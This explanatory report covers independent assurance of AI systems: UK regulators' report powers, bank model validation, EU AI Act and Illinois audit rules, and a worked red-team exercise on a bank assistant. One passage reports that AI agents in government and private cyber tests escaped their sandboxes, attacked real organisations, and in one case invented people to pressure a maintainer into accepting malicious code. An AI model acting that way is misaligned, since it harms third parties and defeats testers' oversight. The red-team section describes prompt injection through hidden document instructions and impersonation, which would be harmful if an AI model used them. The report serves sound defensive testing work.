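Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a similar power over online platforms under section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023. It can obtain a skilled person's report, at the platform's expense, to investigate a possible breach or to understand the risk that the platform will fail in its duties. A report might examine why an AI moderation system that a social network had described as effective keeps missing adults who try to groom children.

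Ofcom must get a skilled person's report in one situation, before it uses its power under the Act to order a platform to use "accredited technology" to find terrorist material or child sexual abuse material. The technology, which will often be an AI classifier, also needs accreditation against minimum standards of accuracy. Parliament required these two outside judgements, one on the platform and one on the tool, because a mistaken order could make a company scan millions of people's messages with software that does not work well.

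The newest of these powers could affect the widest range of AI deployers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the Data Protection Act 2018 so that the data protection regulator can require an organisation to commission a report from an approved person, again at the organisation's expense. Section 166 applies only in finance and Ofcom's power covers only online services, but data protection law applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including an employer that uses AI to sift job applications or a supermarket that uses facial recognition to spot shoplifters.

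A power to order a report creates little steady work for assurance firms. Regulators use such powers selectively, often after something has gone wrong, and they tend to choose assessors with a record in regulated industries. The threat of an order may create more work. A lender that expects the FCA to question its model closely has a reason to pay for an outside test first, but nobody appears to have measured how many lenders do this.

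### Banks must validate their models, but may do it themselves

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out five principles for how banks should manage model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

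The statement treats a model broadly as a quantitative method that turns input data into an output, so it covers both a machine-learning fraud detector and a traditional credit scorecard. The PRA did not write separate principles for AI. In April 2026 the Bank and the PRA told ministers that their approach builds on the statement's technology-agnostic principles, according to regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026).

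A bank first lists its models and ranks them by their complexity and the harm an error could do. People who did not develop the model then examine it. For a fraud detector, they would ask whether the training data resemble the bank's current customers, test the detector on transactions that were not used to train it, compare it with a simpler method and check how its performance changes over time. They can recommend limits on its use or demand fixes. The bank repeats the review at intervals that depend on the model's risk.

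"Independent" in SS1/23 means independent of the people who build and own the model, so a bank's in-house validation team can qualify if it has the standing to object. An in-house team knows the bank's data and can stay with a model for years. However, its members share an employer with the developers and may find it hard to block a model that the chief executive has already announced. An outside firm is more independent of the developers, but the bank remains responsible for the result.

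SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These tend to be the large ones. Smaller lenders may choose to follow the principles, but the statement does not apply to insurers, which have separate rules for their capital models. As a supervisory statement, it sets expectations rather than binding rules, but the PRA could use the binding rules that underlie it to act against a large bank that ignored it.

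Validation is hardest when the bank did not build the model. SS1/23 expects a bank to satisfy itself that a supplier's model meets the standard it applies to its own models, and to validate its own use of the model. A supplier may refuse to disclose the training data or how the model works internally. The bank can still test outputs on its own cases and monitor results, but it will know less about why the model fails.

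This difficulty is now common, since suppliers provided just over half of the most important AI systems in the Bank of England's 2026 survey. In the Bank's 2024 survey, a third of all AI uses were third-party systems, up from 17% in 2022. The 2024 and 2026 figures can't be used to measure growth, because one covers all uses and the other only the most important systems, but it is fairly clear that the third-party share is rising.

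Under SS1/23, a supervisor would have good grounds to object if a large bank had done no more than file its supplier's assurances. Most respondents relied on such assurances, but this does not show that banks were breaking the principles. The respondents probably included many firms to which SS1/23 does not apply, and a firm can rely mainly on its supplier while doing some testing of its own.

Firms reported that 79% of their cloud and computing relationships were with three suppliers, according to 凤凰网. A faulty update from one of those suppliers could affect many banks at once, yet each bank's validation report would have assessed its own model in isolation. A single assessor examining the shared supplier for all the banks would avoid a lot of duplicated work and might find more problems.

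The Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as a "critical third party", and the financial regulators can then require a skilled person's report on the supplier itself. The regime covers the resilience of the supplier's services, so a bank could not use it to find out whether an AI model treats its mortgage applicants fairly.

Firms have so far given little autonomy to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. 凤凰网 reported that 80% of respondents had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These answers suggest that most firms still depend on staff to catch an agent's mistakes. If firms gradually remove those staff, validation before deployment will have to catch more of the mistakes.

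The Treasury Committee's January 2026 report on AI in finance centred on whether the regulators are doing enough, and the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The regulators have mainly responded with closer supervision and guidance. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* reports that the Bank and the PRA planned to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and discuss it more in their regular meetings with firms. In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) set out examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from supervision and from schemes in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support. Neither step obliges a bank to bring in an outside assessor.

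### Voluntary schemes that can serve as evidence

An organisation can obtain a data protection certificate under Article 42 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection statute. The regulator approves the criteria for a certification scheme, and UKAS accredits the bodies that assess organisations against them. A certificate lasts up to three years. The organisation can use it as one element in showing that it complies, and the regulator must take it into account when deciding whether to fine the organisation and how much.

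Few certification schemes exist, and the early ones covered narrow subjects such as the disposal of old IT equipment and the handling of law firms' client files. One early scheme, for age checks, is directly relevant to AI. Websites that host pornography must use highly effective methods to keep children out, and some buy software that estimates a visitor's age from a photograph. The software's supplier can seek a certificate that it handles those photographs lawfully. The certificate would give a website assurance about privacy, but it would not show whether the software can tell a 16-year-old from an 18-year-old, which Ofcom would want to know.

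The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which the government published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles for developers and for the organisations that run AI systems (operators). It covers threats such as an attacker poisoning a model's training data or hiding malicious instructions in a document the model will read. The code requires developers to test a system's security before release ("shall"). It recommends that developers and operators use independent testers with relevant technical skills ("should").

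The wording matters less than it would in a statute, because the code is voluntary. But the code gives buyers specific requirements to put into a contract. A hospital trust, for example, could require a supplier to follow the code and provide a report from an outside tester. The supplier would then be contractually bound to do both, though no Act of Parliament requires it. The European standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a technical standard, which makes such a clause easier to draft.

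A court or regulator might also use the code as a guide to what careful companies do. Data protection law already requires appropriate security for personal data. If hackers tricked the retailer's chatbot into releasing customers' addresses, the regulator could reasonably ask why the company had skipped tests that the government had recommended more than a year earlier. If the company had instead hired an outside tester, the tester's report would be a good defence, provided the tests were relevant and the company had fixed the problems found.

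### What an outside report does for the deployer's legal position

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to scan crowds for wanted people, and Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face it had probably scanned, took the force to court. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done enough to meet this duty, because it had never sought to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

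The manufacturer had declined to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but ruled that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty. A public body therefore has to do more than accept the supplier's word, but the ruling let the force choose how to check the software, so hiring an outside assessor is optional. Where the supplier keeps its data secret, an independent test may be the most practical way.

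The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test their facial recognition software. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference in live performance between ethnic groups or sexes when the police set the matching threshold at 0.6 or higher. At lower settings, the software produced more false alerts for black people. The report gives a force good evidence that it has considered bias if officers keep the threshold at 0.6 or higher, but it would be evidence against a force that lowered the threshold to catch more suspects.

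Private companies do not generally owe the duty that the police breached, but they must not discriminate. An employer whose software puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage can be liable even if it did not know, unless it can justify the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An outside bias audit is evidence of whether the disadvantage exists, and it may support the justification by showing that the employer looked for a fairer alternative. The court would still decide the case on the software's effect, and an audit that tested the wrong groups or an outdated version would be of little help.

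Certificates have similar limits. Under Article 42 of the UK GDPR, certification does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for compliance. In a 2021 statement on outsourcing, the PRA told banks that they could use certificates and reports from their suppliers, but should not assume that having one was sufficient evidence. They had to consider whether it covered the right systems and risks. Banks may also audit a shared supplier jointly with others.

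None of the regimes described here appears to treat a general AI certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, as proof that a deployer has complied with the law. Medical device law comes closest, since a manufacturer that follows certain designated standards can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. But those standards cover device safety and quality. A company that markets an AI management certificate as evidence of "UK compliance" is probably claiming too much.

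A report can also make a client's position worse. If an auditor tells an employer in March that its software rejects too many older applicants, and the employer is still using it unchanged in September, the report helps to prove that the employer knew. Regulators can usually demand such documents, and a claimant may obtain them in a lawsuit. Some companies therefore commission sensitive reviews through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings confidential. This may protect the company, but it also keeps the findings from customers and the people the system affects.

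## Which laws outside the UK require independent assessment, and can British firms carry it out?

The two most important foreign laws for British assurance firms are the EU's AI Act and an Illinois statute signed in July 2026. The AI Act requires an outside body to assess the AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and in some biometric systems. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess their own work. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A British firm could carry out the Illinois audits from London, but it would need a company in an EU member state to certify systems under the AI Act.

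### How the AI Act decides who does the assessment

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 43 sets the procedure, which depends on what the system is for and whether it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and similar uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
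| Stand-alone biometric systems | The developer or a notified body if the developer has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Depends on AI requirements that the EU is adding to each product's own rules | 2 August 2028 for machinery; varies for others |

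AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the listed safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law already requires an outside assessment. The manufacturer follows the product's usual assessment procedure, and the notified body also checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. For example, one notified body would check software that looks for strokes on brain scans against both the medical device rules and the AI rules.

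The EU designed the procedure this way to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of one product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that if product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product, the AI inside does not count as high-risk under this route, even if the AI is what makes the product dangerous. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name. One of their examples is custom-made software that informs medical decisions in which a mistake could kill. Medical device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment.

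AI that is not part of such a product can still be high-risk if it is used in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act. Biometrics is the only area that may require a notified body. The other seven, which include employment, education and law enforcement, use "internal control", in which the developer assesses its own system. Some systems in these areas are not classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow or preparatory task.

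For biometrics, the choice of procedure depends on harmonised standards, the European technical standards that a company can follow to show that it meets the law. These standards are late, and if they are still missing in December 2027 and the European Commission has not issued its own specifications, developers of high-risk biometric systems will generally need a notified body. For police, immigration and asylum systems, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

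According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers relied on self-assessment partly because certifiers had little experience of AI outside product safety. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas after considering whether there are enough capable bodies. A larger supply of competent assessors could therefore lead to more compulsory work for them.

### A British recruitment company in the EU

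Suppose a company in Manchester sells a German retailer software that ranks job applicants. The Act applies to developers outside the EU if they sell there (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The software is not part of a regulated product, but recruitment is on the Annex III list. The company cannot use the exemption for minor tasks because its software profiles people. The software is therefore high-risk, and the company must follow the internal control procedure.

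The company checks its quality management system against the Act, then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements. It also confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documents. If everything complies, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. It also needs a representative in the EU. It does not have to show the software to an outside assessor, although a regulator could ask to see the evidence later. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit for similar hiring tools.

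The company has until 2 December 2027 to do this. If the software is already on the EU market by then, the duties apply only once the company significantly changes its design. But if public authorities are meant to use the software, the company must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Most software companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long. After an assessment, the company would need a new one if it made a substantial modification that it had not planned for.

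The company still doesn't need a notified body if it adds a tool that matches an applicant's face to a passport photograph, because the Act excludes simple identity checks from its high-risk biometric category. But no assessor can approve a tool that infers applicants' emotions from their faces, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

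The German retailer might still insist on an outside bias audit in its contract. However, the Act lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias only when no other data will do and no other party gets access to it. Read literally, the second condition could stop the auditor from analysing the records. The company could run the auditor's tests itself and hand over the totals, but the auditor would then rely on its client's figures.

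### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the Annex III list, and in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for products. The reasons given in the preamble are late standards and slow preparation by national governments. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's assessment rules apply directly.

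While the Omnibus was still a proposal, BSI (2026) objected to several parts of it, above all a change to how notified bodies would assess AI in regulated products. The 2024 Act had let notified bodies examine the data used to train and test the AI. If they were not satisfied with the developer's tests, they could run their own, and as a last resort they could examine the trained model. If the training data were at fault, the developer had to retrain the system before applying again. The Commission's draft dropped the references to these powers. BSI warned that bias and gaps in the data might go undetected in products that affect people's health.

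The final text kept all of these powers, so BSI's account of the change describes only the draft. The new Article 43(3) is stricter than the 2024 version because it also requires an assessment of the developer's quality management system, followed by continuing surveillance. This answers part of the criticism that Jacobs and colleagues made before the text was final. They found that several product procedures did not require an audit of the quality management system, although such an audit is central to the AI Act's own procedures.

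BSI got what it wanted on two other points. It had opposed making the start dates depend on when standards were ready, and the final text sets fixed dates. The draft also said that the Commission's AI Office "may entrust" notified bodies with assessing certain systems built on general-purpose models, and the final text requires it to do so. The clause covers systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It will probably create little work for notified bodies, because it applies only to systems that already need an outside assessment and, biometrics aside, few of those fall within the AI Office's remit.

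BSI has a commercial interest in these changes, since notified bodies charge for their work, but its argument about data was a good one. A reviewer who sees only the paperwork could easily miss that a diagnostic tool was trained mainly on scans of one ethnic group.

### There may not be enough notified bodies

Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, published by Germany's network regulator, explains how a company becomes a notified body, which can perform third-party assessments under the AI Act. A national authority must first check the company's independence and competence, designate it, and notify the Commission and the other member states. Many applicants support their case with accreditation, but accreditation alone does not entitle them to do the work. In March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body accredited for AI biometric systems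 under the Act. DEKRA also needs notification to issue certificates valid under the Act.

Governments have been slow to implement the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks their progress, reported in June 2026 that it was clear which national authorities were responsible in only nine of the 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six.

The shortage could be worst for medical devices. After the Omnibus deal, Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, expected that designation might begin in early 2027 if lawmakers acted swiftly. That would leave less than two years before the August 2028 deadline for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices, and Team-NB predicted bottlenecks. It has an interest in predicting them, because its members would benefit from a lighter designation process, but the timetable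 is tight regardless.

The final Omnibus allows existing notified bodies to assess the AI in products they already cover, provided that authorities have checked their independence and their staff's competence under the product's law. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Allowing these bodies to assess AI should relieve some of the pressure, but BSI pointed out that authorities had judged medical device bodies on their knowledge of medical devices, before the AI Act existed. Such a body may employ excellent cardiologists but nobody who can examine a training dataset. It is also unclear what happens to a body that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision in August 2028.

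### What the EU code asks of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and test them adversarially, but the Act does not require them to involve outsiders. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act.

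Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, such as biological weapons, and experience of evaluating models. They must also have good information security and agree to protect confidential information.

A developer can do without external evaluators if it can show that the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions for a safe comparison. It can also do without them if it has searched early and in good faith and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

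The first exception saves developers from paying for a full external test of every minor update, but it lets them make the initial judgement that a model is safe enough to skip one. The second exception gets harder to use as the number of qualified evaluators grows. If several British firms can show that they know how to test a model's ability to help with cyber attacks, a developer can't easily claim that nobody was available.

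Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which could give specialist firms another source of work.

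### Illinois will require an annual audit

Illinois has gone further than the EU code by requiring large frontier developers to have an outside audit. It is the first US state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Probably only a handful of companies qualify.

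These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

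The auditor examines whether the developer has met its legal duties to follow its own framework, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The compulsory audit does not cover the law's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers.

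A developer whose models are dangerous could therefore pass an Illinois audit. The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds for what counts as a dangerous capability. If it sets the thresholds too high but follows the framework, the auditor may find that it has substantially complied. The law does not require the auditor to test the model. But an auditor could catch a company that promised to test for biological risks before release and then skipped the tests to meet a launch date, which is hard to discover from outside.

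The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no set of rules as settled as the detailed ones this phrase refers to in financial auditing, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what a good audit looks like. The law does not require auditors to have a licence or accreditation.

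Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law doesn't require a developer to change auditors after a few years, or expressly ban an auditor from also selling the developer advice. A court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest, but the text is unclear on this.

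The law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may impose security measures, such as making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises or restricting notes and copies. These are reasonable for some secrets, but they could make it hard for the auditor to check its conclusions later.

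Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The developer may make the same redactions even when the state asks for the report, so officials might have to rely on the auditor for the most sensitive findings.

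A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can bring the case. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is 3% or more. The threat of bad publicity will probably matter more than the fine.

California and New York have similar laws for frontier developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing a common template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) both note that neither California nor New York requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois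 audit as part of a wider move from self-reporting to verification. One state is weak evidence of a trend, but the audit requirement may still have effects beyond Illinois, because the same few companies operate in all three states and officials in California and New York will be able to read the published Illinois reports.

If Congress or a federal agency adopts equivalent requirements, including independent audits, Illinois can let developers comply with those instead of its own.

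### What British firms can do from the UK

British firms can help developers prepare for the AI Act. The recruitment company in Manchester could hire a firm in Leeds to test its software for bias, review its documents and find gaps before it signs the declaration. Since most stand-alone high-risk systems use internal control, this work may be the largest part of the European market open to British specialists. It is not compulsory, so they have to persuade customers that it is worth paying for.

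Notified bodies, by contrast, must be established under the law of a member state under Article 31 of the AI Act, unless they are in a country that has a suitable agreement with the EU under Article 39. The UK does not appear to have one that covers AI. Its 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the EU contains no general mutual recognition of conformity assessments, although British negotiators had asked for it. Britain accepts the CE mark, but the EU does not accept British certificates in return.

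BSI gets around this through a Dutch company. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) lists BSI under the Netherlands, with notified body number 2797. That number belongs to BSI Group The Netherlands B.V. in Amsterdam, while a separate company in Milton Keynes is an approved body for the British market. In *Building trust in AI* (2025), BSI reported that it was working towards designation under the AI Act and that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

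A start-up would find BSI's approach hard to copy, because its Dutch company would itself have to show that it had competent staff, sound procedures and liability insurance. The Act also forbids notified bodies from offering consultancy that could compromise their independence. A small firm that earns most of its income by advising AI developers might have to give up much of that business before it won any certification work.

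A British firm could instead become a subcontractor. A notified body may pass specific tasks, such as testing face recognition, to another firm if the developer agrees, but it remains responsible for the result. However, the Act requires subcontractors to meet the same conditions as notified bodies, and read literally, these include being established in a member state. A British firm should get a clear answer from the national authority before relying on this route.

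The code of practice for general-purpose models is more open, because it sets conditions on external evaluators' expertise and security, not their nationality. A British evaluator such as Apollo Research could test a model for an American developer that sells in the EU. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint external experts and auditors to help monitor the AI systems it supervises. The Omnibus does not limit where they are based, though a particular contract might.

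Illinois does not restrict where an auditor is based either. A British firm would qualify if it had the necessary expertise and no financial interest in the developer. It might need staff in California for weeks at a time, because most of the likely clients are there and can insist that auditors read sensitive documents on site. Developers might also hesitate to show a foreign firm material they consider important to US national security, and the law lets them choose their auditor.

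## How is an independent red-team exercise carried out, and what does a clean result show?

An independent red team agrees with its client on what could go wrong, attacks a copy of the system, grades the responses and reports the failures. The client fixes them and the team attacks again. If the second round finds no failures, the client has good evidence against common ones but little against rare ones.

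In this invented example, a British bank plans to launch a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model rented from an American developer. The assistant can read a customer's balance and transactions, search documents the customer uploads, and start payments. The bank hires an outside firm to red-team the assistant before launch.

### Scope, feared harms and permission

The bank is deciding whether to launch the assistant, so the firm should test it with its normal safeguards switched on. The firm should also test the systems around the language model as well as the model itself. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* describes a new standard for AI security testing from CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms. The standard covers the data sources, memory, tools and connected systems around a model. For the bank, these include the document reader, the customer database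 and the payment service.

The firm and the bank then list the harms they fear. The bank's fraud, complaints and legal staff should help, because they know what has gone wrong with human agents. For each harm, the list needs a rule for what counts as a failure, agreed before anyone sees the results.

| Feared harm | Kind of test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sees someone else's data | Attempts to make the assistant leak data | Any detail from an account the user has not logged in to |
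| Money goes to a criminal | Instructions hidden in an uploaded document | A payment the customer did not ask for |
| A fraudster takes over an account | Impersonation and pressure | The assistant skips an identity check |
| A customer acts on bad information | Ordinary, careless questions | A wrong statement about a fee, a debt or a right to complain |

The testers also need written permission, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer system without authority. The bank's letter of permission lists the testers, the systems, the dates, the kinds of attack allowed, and the people who can stop the test. The bank can only authorise attacks on its own systems, so it may also need consent from the model's developer and the company that hosts the assistant. The letter should set out what the testers must do if they come across a real customer's data, which is normally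 to stop and tell the bank.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, publishes advice for buyers of conventional penetration tests in its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024). Buyers should hand over design documents and any recent vulnerability report, set up test accounts, name staff whom the testers can reach throughout, and have a plan for keeping the business running. They should also agree a realistic amount of time. All of this applies to AI systems too. Buyers can easily save money by shortening the exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published red-team exercises and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks, and a supplier could describe its product as "red-teamed" after either.

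### A realistic copy, with limits on the testers

The firm attacks a copy of the assistant that has the same model version, written instructions, filters, tools and permissions as the live one. The bank fills the copy with invented customers and sends its payments to a dummy ledger. The firm should list every difference it knows about between the copy and the live system, because even small ones can change the result. If the copy lacks the bank's fraud checks, the testers will report payments that the live system would have blocked. If it holds only ten customers' records, the assistant has fewer chances to mix them up.

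The copy also has to protect outsiders from the testers. AI agents now do much of the attacking, and in July 2026 the government's own testers at AISI lost control of some. AISI had run a cyber security challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using agents from seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

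Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. But AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that an agent wrongly concluded it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of the ten runs, from a total of 43 runs with that model. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days later, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

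AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the start of October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it resumed most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

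Private evaluators have had similar problems, and a serious mistake by a testing firm can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that one evaluation partner had built. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and did not find it until August.

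An attacking agent could get past the copy and reach one of the bank's real customers, employees or payment systems. The firm should block every connection except the one to the copy, and keep someone on duty who can stop the test. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends giving agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the agent or on the model's own safeguards. The bank's contract could require the firm to apply these controls and report any escape.

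### Attacking the assistant

The firm usually begins with automated attacks because they take little effort to repeat. One AI model writes an attack and sends it to the assistant, another grades the response, and the first uses the grade to revise its attack. The firm does this for every harm on the list.

The firm can build its tests with Inspect, the free framework that the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in April 2024. Each test combines a set of cases, a procedure for running them and a way of scoring the results. Inspect can handle multi-turn conversations and models that use tools, which the firm needs to test an assistant that starts payments. AISI has since released software for isolating agents during tests and for searching transcripts. AISI's optstop tool keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, so a firm can spend its budget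 where it will learn the most.

A shared framework makes a test easier to repeat. The bank could give the test files to a second firm to rerun next year, or have its own staff run them after each update. But somebody still has to write test cases that suit the bank and check that the grader applies the bank's rules correctly, so two firms that both use Inspect could test very different things.

Human testers follow up on odd responses and try approaches that the automated attacker has not tried. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated success rates on the same set of challenges. Automated attacks did better on most of them, especially those that needed systematic searching, but people sometimes did better on those that needed creative reasoning. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss strange-looking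 inputs that some automated methods find, while automated tools tend to miss certain human strategies, such as spreading an attack over several messages.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a large group of people beat the defences in all 29 scenarios used to compare them with an automated attack. A scenario counted as beaten if any one participant succeeded, so the bank can't infer from this how a team of two or three would do. The result suggests, though, that a determined crowd of criminals would find weaknesses that a small team had missed. The bank should probably pay for both kinds of testing and ask the firm to report them separately.

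### Grading and severity

In the first round, the firm makes 300 attempts and confirms six failures. In three, instructions hidden in a document lead the assistant to prepare a payment. One response includes another customer's name, and two give the wrong overdraft fee.

An AI grader can miscount failures. If it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good responses, then in 300 attempts with six real failures, it would catch about five and raise about six false alarms. People who review only the flagged responses will remove the false alarms but never see the failure the grader missed. They should also read a random sample of the responses that passed, and all those involving the most serious harms.

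Grading errors can also make two equally safe products look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that each fail half the time. A grader judges 80% of responses correctly for both but makes different kinds of mistakes with each, so on average it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. A bank choosing between two suppliers on their reported failure rates could pick the wrong one.

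The firm then rates each failure's severity by how much harm it could do, how many customers it could affect, how easily an attacker could repeat it, and whether another control would catch it. The hidden instructions and the leaked name would both be critical, because a criminal might use them against any customer. The wrong fee is less serious, though it could become a compliance problem if thousands of people relied on it. The overall failure rate can't replace these ratings, because a single leaked name could justify delaying the launch.

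### The report, the fixes and the retest

A useful report gives the bank enough detail to reproduce each failure and to work out what the firm did not test. It should state the exact version of the assistant, the test dates, the testers' instructions, the number of attempts to produce each harm, the grading rules and the known grading errors.

Kaur (2026) proposes a reporting template along these lines in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact figures for both failures and attempts. It also matters what is counted as an attempt. Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts for Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate from these figures how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to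 a user.

To fix the payment failure, the bank could make the customer confirm each payment on a separate screen that shows who will receive the money. This is safer than telling the assistant to ignore the wording that fooled it, because an attacker could change the wording. The bank can also limit the database connection so that it returns only the logged-in customer's records. Both controls would still work if an attacker fooled the model.

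In the retest, the firm repeats the six attacks that worked and makes 300 new attempts of the same kinds. It also asks ordinary questions, because an assistant that refuses every payment would pass a security test but be useless. Afterwards the firm removes the accounts and documents it planted, and the bank checks that they are gone, as the NCSC advises.

### What no failures in 300 attempts means

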